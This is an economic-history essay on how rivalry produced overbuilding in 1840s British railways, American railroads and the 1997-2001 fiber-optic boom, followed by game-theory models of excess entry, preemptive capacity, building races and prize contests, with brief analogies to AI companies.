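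If he is right, the established companies helped to start the mania and were not just defending themselves against it. The newcomers of 1845 cannot have caused decisions made in 1843, but rivalry among the established companies might have. All three of the companies that threatened the London and South Western were established ones.

Better evidence would come from cases where a threat disappeared. When Parliament rejected a competitor's bill, a company that had planned a branch purely for defence should have dropped it, while one seeking growth or a higher share price should have carried on. The order of events in each district would also help, since a defensive branch should follow a competitor's survey. Traffic records could show whether main lines with protective branches kept more revenue than similar lines without them.

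Comments from the time are less useful evidence. *The Economist* suggested in November 1848 that companies had built few of their lines on merit and had mainly wanted to block rivals. By then dividends were falling, and directors had an incentive to blame their competitors.

### How much track was unnecessary?

The economic historian Mark Casson approached the problem by designing a better network, using more than 2,000 sets of plans that promoters had deposited with the authorities, including some for lines that nobody built. *The evolution of the British railway network, 1825-1914* lists the real network's main faults as duplicate routes, badly placed hubs and too few connections where lines crossed. The network also had too many dead-end branches and too few cross-country routes.

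Casson's later book, *The World's First Railway System*, presents a complete alternative network. Britain had about 20,000 miles of railway in 1914, and Casson's design provides equivalent service with 13,000, or 35% less. The saving in construction cost is smaller, about 25%, because the design needs larger facilities in some places. Descriptions of the excess can sound inconsistent because the extra 7,000 miles or so are 35% of the real network's length but more than 50% of the length of Casson's.

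This is the closest thing to a measurement of socially excessive railway building in Britain, but it covers the 1914 network, about two-thirds of which opened after 1853, so it does not measure the excess from the 1840s mania. For the earlier network, the best figures come from people who had helped to create it. Samuel Laing, a railway chairman who had served on the Railway Board, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that about 25% of the money had been wasted. The engineer Robert Stephenson first put the waste at 14–18%, then at 20%, and then at about 25%. These were informed guesses that were not based on detailed alternative plans.

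Even the higher guess leaves most of the disappointment unexplained. If the established companies could have carried the same traffic on a network that cost 25% less, their average return of 3.3% in 1850 would have been 4.4%. Lower running costs would have raised it a little more. But investors in the mania had hoped for 7–10%, so even an efficient layout would have disappointed them. Bad planning also caused some of the waste, so rivalry between companies can explain only part of it.

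Casson doubts that competition between companies led to more building. Established companies often defeated new promoters, and rival promoters often defeated each other, so promoters built only a small proportion of the lines they proposed. He thinks the tactics of rival companies undermined many worthwhile independent schemes. This is a good argument that rivalry made the network worse, but a weaker one that rivalry did not make it bigger, because we can infer little from the high failure rate about how much companies would have built without rivals.

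### Parliament's part

Parliament had to approve every line, so it could have prevented most of the duplication by rationing approvals, as the Railway Board wanted. Casson sees this as a wasted opportunity and blames members of Parliament, who wanted voters to see them fighting for their own constituencies at the expense of neighbouring ones.

Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, tested whether MPs traded votes to get around the rules against self-interest. Committees of five MPs judged the railway bills, and an MP could not sit on a committee if he or his constituents had an interest in one of its bills. But two MPs on different committees could each vote for the bill the other wanted. In 1846 Viscount Pollington, the member for Pontefract, sat on the committee that considered a railway through Guildford. The member for Guildford, who had also invested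 several thousand pounds in that railway, sat on the committee that considered a line to Pontefract. Both lines passed. There is no proof that the two men made a bargain, so Esteves and Geisler Mesevage looked for a pattern across all the committees. They found that a bill was more likely to pass when its supporters could trade votes, and estimate that such trades account for nearly a quarter of the bills approved.

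The estimate is fairly convincing because MPs had acquired their interests long before they knew which committees they would join, so they could not have arranged to be useful to one another. Among listed companies, those whose bills could have passed through vote trading were worth about 16% less than the others, after adjusting for money that shareholders still owed. So vote trading seems to have let through some of the weaker lines. The rivalry behind it was between towns that each wanted a railway, not between companies competing for customers.

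### Would planners have done better?

In *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*, Odlyzko (2016) accepts Casson's design but doubts that a stronger Railway Board would have produced anything like it. The Board could only assess schemes that promoters brought to it, and it had no railway engineers on its staff. Some of the duplication also already existed. Casson's network would have served Southampton and Bristol from London with a single trunk line, but by 1845 each city had its own line.

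His main objection is that planners would have shared the mistaken ideas of the time. Most people believed that railways made their money by connecting large cities, so they wanted "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible and bypassed the towns in between. Promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway had expected the average passenger to travel 31 miles, but the actual average in early 1843 was 14. The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, was an enthusiast for direct lines, and the Board supported one of the most prominent, the Trent Valley Railway. In 1852 John Hawkshaw told a meeting of his fellow engineers that government planners would have laid down rigid straight lines and left many towns without a service. Many leading railway engineers were present, and the report of the meeting records no disagreement from them.

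A government planner in 1845 would also have misjudged growth. Railway companies expected traffic on a new line to rise for a year or two and then stay level. Yet the general view was that Britain would eventually need 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway, about the length of its toll roads. A government that planned for that mileage might have built more track than the companies did.

Odlyzko argues persuasively that a planner would not have produced Casson's network, but less persuasively that a planned network would have been worse than the one actually built. In November 1845 *The Times* attacked the Board for favouring existing railways over direct lines and for wanting many branches and as few trunk lines as possible. That policy sounds rather like what Casson recommends. Odlyzko quotes the attack, and notes that others blamed the Board for the opposite.

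He also points out that Parliament did not become more lenient after it abolished the Board. It passed 121 of 249 schemes in the 1845 session and 272 of 558 in the 1846 session, or 49% both times. But the steady approval rate doesn't show that Parliament's judgement was steady, because applications had more than doubled and a Parliament that was rationing railways would have approved a smaller share of them. (Casson, whom Odlyzko quotes, says Parliament had accepted almost all of the Board's recommendations, but Campbell and Turner count about a third as ignored.)

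The belief in direct lines also made rivalry more dangerous than it needed to be. A new straight line between two cities seriously threatens an older, winding one only if most of the older line's revenue comes from people travelling the whole way. Directors who assumed this was the case spent heavily to protect their long-distance traffic, even though the local trips that supplied much of their business were fairly safe. They sometimes bought the threatening project outright, as with the Trent Valley. Forecasting errors and rivalry are therefore hard to count as separate causes, because directors who understood where their passengers were going would still have competed but would have had less reason to build.

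### Parallel lines in America

American railroads had more land to cover than British ones, but they also built competing routes. The network doubled from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 70,000 in the early 1870s. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that the boom before the panic of 1873 involved "ruinous duplication of lines". He also blames construction in thinly populated states and heavy borrowing, with bonds paying for more than three-quarters of the building. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

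Railroads competed most fiercely on routes between Chicago and the Atlantic coast. *Railroad Reorganization* (Daggett, 1908) reports that five independent lines came to compete for Chicago's business, all ready to cut prices deeply. Once a railroad has paid for its track, almost any price above the cost of running the train is better than an empty train. In 1874 the Baltimore & Ohio reached Chicago and quarrelled with the Pennsylvania Railroad over access to New York, and a price war followed. The price of sending 100 pounds of grain from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents in December 1873 to 30 cents in March 1875. The companies repeatedly agreed to raise prices and then broke their agreements. In 1881 the price fell to 12.5 cents.

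Some of this capacity was idle as well as unprofitable. In 1879 an official of the Baltimore & Ohio complained that competitors' low prices had left the railroad so short of freight that it repeatedly moved empty cars east from Chicago.

Builders kept adding lines despite the price wars. In 1882 the Nickel Plate railroad opened between Buffalo and Chicago, close beside a line that William Vanderbilt controlled, and Vanderbilt's side bought control of it within days. The West Shore railroad followed the route of Vanderbilt's New York Central up the Hudson River and across to Buffalo. It went bankrupt in 1884, and the New York Central leased it the next year. Many people suspected that the promoters of both lines had built them in order to be bought out. If so, the plan could work even without enough traffic for two railroads, as long as the existing railroad stood to lose more from the competition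 than it would spend on buying the new line.

This motive differs from the one Campbell and Turner describe in Britain, where companies built to defend lines they already owned. It is also harder to excuse as a forecasting error, because a promoter could expect the duplicate line to lose money and still expect to profit from building it. But two famous cases do not show how common the practice was.

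The largest wave of failures came in the 1890s. In 1893 alone, courts took control of more than 27,000 miles of railroad, with almost $2 billion in stocks and bonds. Between 1894 and 1898, creditors forced the sale of 40,503 miles. The two totals may overlap, since a railroad could fall under court control in one year and be sold in another.

Daggett blames both unrestricted competition and unrestricted issues of stocks and bonds. The failed companies had different histories. The Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe had built extensions to compete with other railroads. The Union Pacific had high construction costs, unprofitable branches and a debt to the government. The Erie had never recovered from its owners' financial battles in the 1860s and early 1870s. All of them owed more each year than they could pay. Price wars reduced a railroad's revenue but not its bond payments. A fall in revenue could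 therefore bankrupt a company with large debts, while a company financed by shares might have survived it by cutting its dividend.

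## Why did the fiber boom leave so much capacity unused?

Optical fiber is a hair-thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. American phone companies began using it in the 1970s. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, these companies and new competitors laid about four times as much long-distance fiber as the country had before. Before he wrote about the railway manias, he worked at AT&T, where he studied how fast internet traffic was growing.

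By late 2002, most companies that specialised in carrying data over long distances had filed for bankruptcy protection. Much of their fiber was dark, meaning it had no equipment sending light through it. Revenue on Britain's railways in the 1840s had fallen about a third short of forecasts, but the best-known forecast of internet traffic was too high by a factor of more than a thousand over four years. That error explains much of the collapse, but not why a company with a realistic forecast also failed.

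### The new networks and the money behind them

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T had a regulated monopoly over American phone service. The government let competitors into long distance in 1969 and broke up AT&T in 1984, but regional monopolies kept control of local calls. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged local, long-distance and cable companies to enter one another's markets. Hundreds of new local phone companies followed, according to the Harvard Business School case study *Level (3) Communications in 2001* (Silverman and Huntsberger, 2001). Web traffic was also growing quickly, and several companies set out to build national networks to carry it. Seven of them had announced the following plans by December 1999.

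| Company | Planned US route miles | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwest | 18,850 | 1999 |
| GTE | 17,000 | 1999 |
| Global Crossing | 19,500 | 1999 |
| Broadwing | 18,000 | 2000 |
| Williams | 22,000 | 2000 |
| Enron | 20,000 | 2000 |
| Level 3 | 16,000 | 2001 |

Together these networks come to about 131,000 miles. According to Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update*, all the long-distance carriers surveyed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, had a total of 107,000 miles at the end of 1996. The comparison somewhat overstates how much digging these networks required, because companies sometimes bought strands in each other's cables, as Enron did for part of its network.

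Many companies also laid fiber in the same cities. British railway promoters needed Parliament's approval for every line, but the 1996 Act required local governments to accommodate any company that wanted to install fiber. *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (The Seattle Times, 2002) reported that more than 30 companies put cable in Seattle and that crews dug up the street outside one hair salon 28 times after 1990. In Washington, D.C., a consultant told Gerena, who covered the industry for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company was laying fiber beside fiber installed the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

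An 18,000-mile network cost about $3 billion to build, and the industry borrowed much of its money. Noam's *The Fundamental Volatility of the Digital Economy* reports that American telecom companies borrowed more than $320 billion between 1999 and 2001. Level 3's long-term debt rose from $137 million in 1997 to $7.3 billion in 2000. Its sales of $1.2 billion in 2000 did not cover its running costs, and it also had to pay $282 million in interest.

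Investors put up with such losses partly because they treated fiber as a sign of success. Noam writes that stock analysts judged companies by how much fiber they had. A company that built more could borrow more, and its higher share price helped pay for further building. For a time, selling spare fiber also looked very profitable. In 2000 Global Crossing sold 3% of the fiber in its Asian cable for 18% of what it had spent on the whole cable. At that price, it could have recovered the entire cost by selling a sixth of the fiber.

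The price of dark fiber then fell by more than 40% in the United States during the second half of 2000 and early 2001, and by as much as 80% on the more competitive routes. The builder 360networks filed for bankruptcy in June 2001, and Global Crossing had followed by February 2002. Analysts quoted that month in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) blamed the new carriers for seeking growth at all costs. WorldCom, one of the biggest carriers, was soon in trouble over accounting irregularities of more than $7.4 billion.

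American internet traffic still grew by 85% in 2002, according to an analyst quoted in the trade magazine Laser Focus World. But Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, reported that the price of bandwidth, or data-carrying capacity, had been falling by an average of 65% a year. If a carrier's price falls by 65% while its traffic doubles, its revenue falls by 30%.

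### How one fiber came to do the work of many

A fiber can carry many colours of light at once, and each colour, or channel, can carry its own stream of data. Equipment at one end combines the colours, and equipment at the other end separates them. This technique, called wavelength-division multiplexing, lets a company raise the capacity of a buried cable by changing the equipment attached to it.

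In 1998 the best equipment could send 40 channels through a fiber at 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) a second each, or 100 gigabits a second in total. By the end of 2000 it could send nearly 160 channels at 10 gigabits a second each, or about 1,600 in total. Better equipment had raised the capacity of a single fiber 16-fold in about two years, with no new trenches needed.

Odlyzko estimates that in the four years to the end of 2001, the length of American long-distance fiber grew fivefold and new equipment increased the amount each fiber could carry 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. The extra fiber alone would have roughly matched the growth in demand, but with the new equipment, the fiber already in the ground in 1997 could have carried the traffic of 2001 many times over. Even if demand had then doubled every year and nobody had laid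 another mile, demand would have taken about seven years to return to its 1997 share of potential capacity.

This calculation slightly overstates the usefulness of the old fiber. Some strands handled the fastest signals badly, and a carrier might find it cheaper to lay a new type than to equip an old one. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) quotes the president of the Telecommunications Industry Association making this argument, although his group had an interest in new orders. The same progress could also make recently laid fiber obsolete. Odlyzko's impression, in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023), is that carriers never lit much of the fiber from around 2000 because better fiber came on the market.

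Companies had always meant to leave some fiber dark. Construction work made up more than 70% of the cost of a network, so extra strands were cheap to add while the trench was open. Lighting them was expensive, but the cost was falling quickly. According to one estimate in the Harvard case, the average cost of lighting a channel across a 17,000-mile network fell from $90 million to $15 million in three years. A company that expected to need 100 channels eventually would have overspent heavily by lighting them all at the start.

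Putting many strands in each cable was often sensible, but building so many separate networks is harder to justify. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) counts about $100 billion spent on long-distance fiber as a waste, aside from some indirect benefits. If that is right, the capacity was idle, unprofitable, and a net loss to society.

Some builders thought low prices would create the demand they needed. Level 3 laid 12 pipes along its route and left several empty so it could later pull newer and cheaper fiber through them. It planned to cut prices by about half each year and expected demand to triple in response, which would have raised revenue by 50% a year.

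A Swiss university network provides a partial test of this idea. In December 1998 it tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. Over almost five years, traffic on the link grew 88% a year while capacity grew 165% a year. Universities are unusual customers, and this was a test of capacity rather than price. But ordinary customers had less opportunity to use the new long-distance networks. Most people reached the internet through slow phone modems, and in Seattle, running fiber a few hundred feet from the street into a building could cost $200,000.

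### Laid, lit and used

Reports of how much fiber was idle often mixed up different measures. A cable might have 100 fibers, each able to carry 100 channels. If its owner has lit ten fibers and uses ten channels on each, and those channels are on average 10% full, then 90% of the fibers are dark, 1% of the possible channels are in use, and the cable carries 0.1% of the data it could carry if fully equipped. The equipment already attached may still be running at a normal level.

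The proportions in this example come from the research firm TeleGeography, which estimated that about 10% of fibers carried traffic and that these used only 10% of their channels. Other estimates differed widely.

| What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AT&T's long-distance fiber that was lit, end of 1996 | 53% |
| All laid fiber that was lit, 2000 (Silverman and Huntsberger) | Under 7% |
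| Carriers' fiber that was lit, 2001 (Merrill Lynch) | 35% |
| Fibers carrying traffic, about 2002 (TeleGeography) | 10% |
| Average use of available capacity, 2001 (Merrill Lynch) | 3% |
| Use of internet backbone capacity, about 2002 (the research firm RHK) | 5–15% |

Industry-wide estimates of the share of fiber that was lit in 2000–2002 range from under 7% to 35%, partly because carriers kept the information secret. Sprint, for instance, would not tell The Seattle Times how much of its Seattle network was in use.

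The popular claim that only 5% of fiber was lit has no clear source. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* gave the figure in 2001, and The Seattle Times wrote the following January that an estimated 95% was dark. Neither said whose estimate it was. Hardy suggests that people confused the share of capacity in use with the share of fiber that was lit. In March 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that American networks used an average of 3% of their capacity, which would have made the 5% claim easy to believe. The same study estimated that 35% of fiber was lit.

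TeleGeography did produce a figure below 5%. In an article published after both newspaper stories, Dreazen quotes the firm's estimate that only 2.7% of installed fiber was in use. That figure probably measures the share of potential capacity in use, since TeleGeography put the share of fibers carrying traffic at 10%.

Merrill Lynch's 3% figure also makes the unused capacity sound worse than it was. Its analysts explained in Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) that the figure was a national average, that peak traffic could be many times higher, and that it excluded the spare capacity networks keep in case a line fails. Average use between 1985 and 1990 had been about 15%. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (Odlyzko, 2003) found that internet backbones, the main links between cities, ran at 10–15% of capacity. Odlyzko argued that use was low because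 companies can add capacity only in large steps and were preparing for rapid growth, not because they were being wasteful.

In 2002 Merrill Lynch revised its method to include the spare capacity and put average use at 6.6% in 2000 and 10.7% in 2002. If 15% was normal, working networks had a little over twice the capacity they needed in 2000. Another firm, TeleChoice, compared lit capacity with expected peak demand on 22 routes between major cities. On 14 of them, expected demand was at least 70% of capacity, the traditional point for lighting more fiber, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut*. Most of the surplus was in dark fiber and empty channels, which companies had never paid to equip.

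Fiber makers took this argument too far. In early 2002, OFS Fitel assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, multiplied average utilization of 10.7% by ten to get 107%, and predicted a shortage as early as that winter. But internet backbones were still using only a small part of their capacity.

Odlyzko estimated that traffic on all US internet backbones averaged about 300 gigabits a second in late 2002. Peak traffic was three or four times that. A single fiber with 80 channels of 10 gigabits a second could carry 800, so two fully equipped fibers could have handled the combined peak, although the data had to reach many different cities. About 40 companies had internet backbones, and cables were being laid with as many as 432 fibers each.

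### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The most influential forecast came from UUNET, a large internet backbone company owned by WorldCom. A later industry report traced the claim that traffic doubled every three months to a WorldCom press release from February 1997. That year, a paper from the software company Inktomi quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, and estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998, and the FCC also used it. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for it in both agencies' reports.

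Internet traffic did briefly grow about as fast as claimed. US backbones carried about 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) of data a month in December 1994 and about 1,500 two years later. Traffic was doubling roughly every 112 days as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought ordinary people online. Growth then slowed to about one doubling a year. Odlyzko estimates that monthly traffic was 2,500–4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 40,000–70,000 in December 2001, about a 17-fold increase in four years if we compare the midpoints of those ranges.

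| Rate of growth | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.6 times | About 25,000 times |
| Tripling every year | 3 times | 81 times |
| Doubling every year | 2 times | 16 times |

Traffic measurements after 1994 are rough because most internet companies did not publish their figures. Around 2000, RHK thought traffic was tripling every year. Even at that rate, it would grow only 81-fold in four years.

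Simple arithmetic could have refuted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, and railway investors in 1846 could have used it to see the danger they were in. At that rate, traffic would have grown nearly 17 million times from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million internet users would then have accounted for about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

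WorldCom officials later said the figure had referred to the capacity of UUNET's network. O'Dell measured this capacity by multiplying the speed of each line by its length, and on that measure it grew about sevenfold a year between mid-1997 and mid-1999. In *off-topic*, a discussion on a network engineers' mailing list, Coluccio (2010) asked what had happened to the traffic in this measure. A new line between two cities would raise UUNET's total even if nobody sent data over it. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* reports that O'Dell later said traffic was doubling only once a year.

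Forecasters made things worse by applying the internet's supposed growth to the entire long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only about 10% of that network's bandwidth. Phone calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year, while companies' private data lines used the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. If total use in 1997 was 100 units and internet traffic doubled annually, then after four years the internet would use 160 units, private lines 173 and phone calls 66. The total is about 400, which matches Odlyzko's estimate that demand grew fourfold.

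### What rivalry added to the false forecast

Anyone who believed UUNET's claim had a good reason to build. If internet traffic started at a tenth of the network's bandwidth and grew 25,000-fold in four years, total demand would rise at least 2,500-fold, so even a 500-fold increase in capacity would leave a severe shortage. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, cited a doubling every three or four months as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand within the next few years. Borrowing billions of dollars for another national network would have been much harder with a forecast of fourfold growth.

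*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a Richmond Fed article, argues that new technology and regulation made the market's future highly uncertain, so companies could make reasonable bets that turned out badly. On this view, the boom was not simply a bubble. *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2004) similarly shows how uncertainty about the size of demand can produce a crash.

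The Richmond Fed account explains why a sensible company might enter a market whose rules had just changed. A newcomer could hope to take business from AT&T even if total traffic grew slowly. But long-distance service had been open to competitors well before 1996, so the Act cannot fully explain the new national networks. Evidence against the traffic forecast was also public by October 1998, when Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published their much lower estimate.

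Many engineers already knew the forecast was wrong. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list what they had believed during the boom. According to his summary of the discussion, veterans at large internet providers had rejected UUNET's claim by the late 1990s but did not say so in public. Some felt loyal to colleagues at UUNET, and some found the claim useful when they wanted a bigger budget. Genuity, a smaller provider, kept quiet because it feared people would suspect it of losing market share.

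Managers at AT&T's internet business had made a similar mistake about their own market share. At the end of 2000 they were telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so its market share was doubling every year, but the tenfold figure made it seem to be losing more than half its share. When Odlyzko explained this to them, many people in the room seemed disappointed. He suggests that the apparent loss had been a good argument for getting more money from the corporation.

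The false forecast could therefore make a company that was ahead think it had to catch up. If it then built more, competitors would see its new cables and equipment orders but not its traffic, and might take the construction as evidence of demand. People made the same mistake with UUNET's figure, reading the rate at which a company was adding capacity as a measure of customer demand.

Global Crossing failed even though it avoided the forecasting error. It built the first transatlantic cable not owned by a group of established phone companies, and planned to sell capacity to newcomers whom those companies would otherwise overcharge. Odlyzko, who learned about the business plan when he was consulted on lawsuits after the crash, reports that it assumed demand would double about once a year. The company expected competitors to struggle to get the special undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and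 permits, but many succeeded, encouraged by the exaggerated growth figures. By about 2002, the transatlantic cables had 2.7 terabits (trillion bits) per second of lit capacity, out of a potential 12.3.

Suppose traffic across an ocean is 1 unit and doubles every year. A company that lays a cable with room for 8 units will fill it in three years. If three competitors lay cables of the same size, there is room for 32 units, and filling them takes five years. Until then, all four companies have spare capacity, and carrying extra data costs them almost nothing, so each can keep cutting its price to win customers. The first company could therefore go bankrupt before its cable is full, even if it forecast traffic perfectly.

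Global Crossing had other problems, including an expansion into land networks that Odlyzko considers a major reason it failed. Its story also comes largely from his account, and one company's plan is weak evidence of how the others made their decisions. Accurate traffic figures would probably have kept some of its competitors out, or at least made lenders more careful, but companies would still have been tempted to build. Crowe wanted Level 3 to be the dominant, low-cost carrier of data. A company with that goal may build even when there is already enough fiber, if it expects its competitors to fail first.

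## How can rivalry make firms build too much?

Global Crossing failed despite a realistic forecast of demand. Economists have several models of how competition can lead companies to build too much even when their forecasts are right. Depending on their assumptions, these models predict either that companies will waste resources while their investors break even or that most of the companies will fail.

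### Too many networks

Mankiw and Whinston's point about set-up costs matters more when anyone can enter the market. Suppose again that price = 100 − quantity and each unit of capacity costs 20, but that each company must also spend 100 to set up its own network. If n companies each choose their most profitable capacity given what the others build, each builds 80/(n + 1) units and earns (80/(n + 1))² before its set-up cost. Companies enter as long as they can recover the 100, so seven enter, each earning exactly 10² = 100.

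| Networks | Total capacity | Price | Profit per company | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 611 | 2,644 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | 156 | 2,672 |
| 7 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 2,450 |

Total benefit (the customers' gain plus the companies' profits) is highest with three networks. The fourth company sells 16 units, but the other three would have sold 12 of them without it. The four extra units are worth 72 more than they cost to provide, which is less than the network's setup cost of 100. The company enters anyway because it earns 256 before the setup cost.

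Seven companies would build only 17% more capacity than three, but they would spend 40% more (2,100 instead of 1,500). Most of the extra money would pay for duplicate networks, even though all the capacity would be in use. The fiber boom was similar, because each company dug its own trenches.

In AI, the closest thing to a set-up cost may be the cost of training a model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that a training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Each lab has to train its own. Data centers are more like the units of capacity that cost 20 each, because a second one costs about as much as the first and can serve about as many customers. Business stealing is therefore a better reason to expect too many similar models than too many data centers, although training the extra models takes up data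 center space.

The example also assumes that every network offers the same service. If a newcomer offers something different, customers gain from the variety, and Mankiw and Whinston show that too few companies may then enter. Three networks is the best number only if the government can limit entry but cannot control prices. If it could control both, the best choice would be a single network with 80 units, for a total benefit of 3,100.

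Since everyone in the example knows what demand will be, the owners of all seven networks get their money back. Business stealing alone therefore does not explain the bankruptcies in railways and fiber. But it leaves companies no margin for error. If customers turn out to value each unit at 10 less than expected, the price with seven networks falls from 30 to 20, and every company loses its whole set-up cost and goes bankrupt. After the same mistake with three networks, each company would still make a profit of 100.

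### Building capacity to keep a competitor out

A company that builds first may build extra capacity to discourage others from entering. In the same market, a company with no competitors would build 40 units. If the first company builds 60 instead, and a second company expects it to sell everything it can produce, the second company's best option is to add 10 units and sell them at a price of 30. That only just covers its set-up cost, so it has no reason to enter.

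With its competitor gone, the first company would sell 50 units, the quantity that brings in the most revenue, and leave capacity for 10 idle. It would earn a profit of 1,200, which is less than the 1,500 it could make if nobody threatened to enter, but more than the 700 it would make by building capacity for 40 and letting the newcomer in. The economist Michael Spence described this strategy in 1977, and it is one way a sensible company could end up with capacity it never uses.

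In 1980, Avinash Dixit found a weakness in the strategy. If the newcomer entered anyway with 20 units, the first company would not want to sell all 60 of its units, because the price would fall to 20. It would earn more by selling 40 units at a price of 40. At that price the newcomer would make 400 before its set-up cost, so a newcomer that thought this through would enter. Spare capacity keeps competitors out only if they believe its owner would use it after they entered.

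American railroads and fiber carriers cut prices to fill their capacity, but newcomers kept building. AI companies can run research on their spare chips, a use that railroads did not have for spare track. That research does not lower prices this year, though, so it would deter a newcomer only if it led to a better model.

Companies can also hinder a competitor by reserving the inputs it needs. BIS's 2026 annual report warns that shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment may add to over-investment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity and are then more exposed if demand is lower than expected. Dixit's objection does not apply here, because chips that one company has reserved are unavailable to others even if it never uses them. While supply is fixed, though, these contracts mostly change who gets the chips. They cause overbuilding if suppliers treat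 the orders as evidence of lasting demand and expand their factories.

### Racing to be first

Rivalry can also affect when companies build. Suppose a network costs $100 million and interest is 10% a year. There is room for only one network, and the annual profit it could earn starts at zero and rises by $500,000 a year as the market grows. A company with no competitors would build in year 20, when the annual profit reaches $10 million. Until then, waiting would save the company more in interest than it would lose in profit.

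If two companies can build and only the first will earn anything, neither can safely wait until year 20. One might plan to build in year 19, so the other would plan for year 18, and so on back to year 10. In year 10 the value of all the future profits is exactly $100 million, so building any earlier would lose money. The race causes the network to be built ten years earlier and eliminates the builder's gain, which would have been worth about $19 million in year 10 if the company could have waited until year 20.

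The race does, however, give customers the network sooner. If they gain half as much each year as the company makes in profit, the best time to build for the company and its customers together is a little after year 13. Competing companies then build about three years too early, while a company without competitors would build almost seven years too late.

For its first ten years, the network in this example earns less than the interest on its cost. If its lenders won't wait, the company can go bankrupt even though the network would eventually have paid for itself. Shareholders' existing commitments helped the British railways of the 1830s through a similar wait.

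In Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1985 model of such races, companies move earlier and earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. Second place is worth nothing in the example, so the winner also ends up with nothing. If the runner-up could make a reasonable profit, the companies would have less reason to hurry. How much AI companies rush therefore depends on what they think will happen to the runner-up.

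Uncertainty normally gives a company another reason to wait. Suppose a network costs $100 million to build and is equally likely to be worth $180 million or $60 million, and the company will learn which in a year. Building now makes an average profit of $20 million. If the company waits, it can build only if the network is worth $180 million, so it has an even chance of making $80 million and otherwise loses nothing. That averages $40 million, or about $36 million after discounting for a year's interest, so waiting is better.

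But if a competitor would take the whole market during that year, waiting is worth nothing, so the company builds now and loses $40 million half the time. In this example, even a 45% chance of losing the market is enough to make building now the better choice. Steven Grenadier showed in 2002 that competition can destroy most of the value of waiting. Companies in such a race can go bust often even if they all assess the odds correctly.

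Some later work suggests that rivalry can also make firms delay. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, recounts Helen Weeds's finding that two competitors may both hold back when the outcome is uncertain enough. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make companies deploy AI systems too early when being first is an advantage, but too late when they would rather watch a competitor experiment. A cloud company could similarly wait to see whether other companies' data centers fill up. Rivalry speeds up construction only if companies think they would lose more by being late than they would gain from what they learn by waiting.

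Tan's own model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all human cognitive tasks. If an AGI catastrophe would hurt everyone no matter who caused it, a company cannot protect itself by holding back, so the danger does not slow the race. The prospect of a financial crash might have a similar but weaker effect. If a crash would cut off funding for every AI company, each one has less reason to be careful. But a company with little debt would probably do better in a crash than one that had borrowed heavily, which gives AI companies a reason for caution that the companies in Tan's model do not have.

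### Spending to win a prize

Companies sometimes compete for a dominant position that only one can hold. In the standard model of such contests, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses a rule of this type to divide the rewards among AI developers.

If the prize is worth V, the other companies spend Y between them, and one company spends x, then its average profit is

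V × x/(x + Y) − x.

If each company's chance of winning a prize worth V equals its share of total spending, a company that spends x while its rivals spend Y in total expects a profit of V × x/(x + Y) − x. This profit is highest when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal companies, Y is (n − 1) times x, so each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize and together they spend (n − 1)/n of it. For a prize of $100 billion, two companies would spend $25 billion each, or half the prize in total. Five would spend $16 billion each, or 80% of the prize in total. If the spending only determines who wins, almost all of it is wasted.

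Suppose five companies each spend $16 billion for a one in five chance of winning $100 billion. That chance is worth $20 billion on average, so it makes sense for all five to compete, even though four will lose everything they spend. Widespread failure is therefore weak evidence that companies made a mistake. But an investor who owned all five would spend $80 billion and make a $20 billion profit. When investors as a group lose money, as they did in fiber, something else must have gone wrong too.

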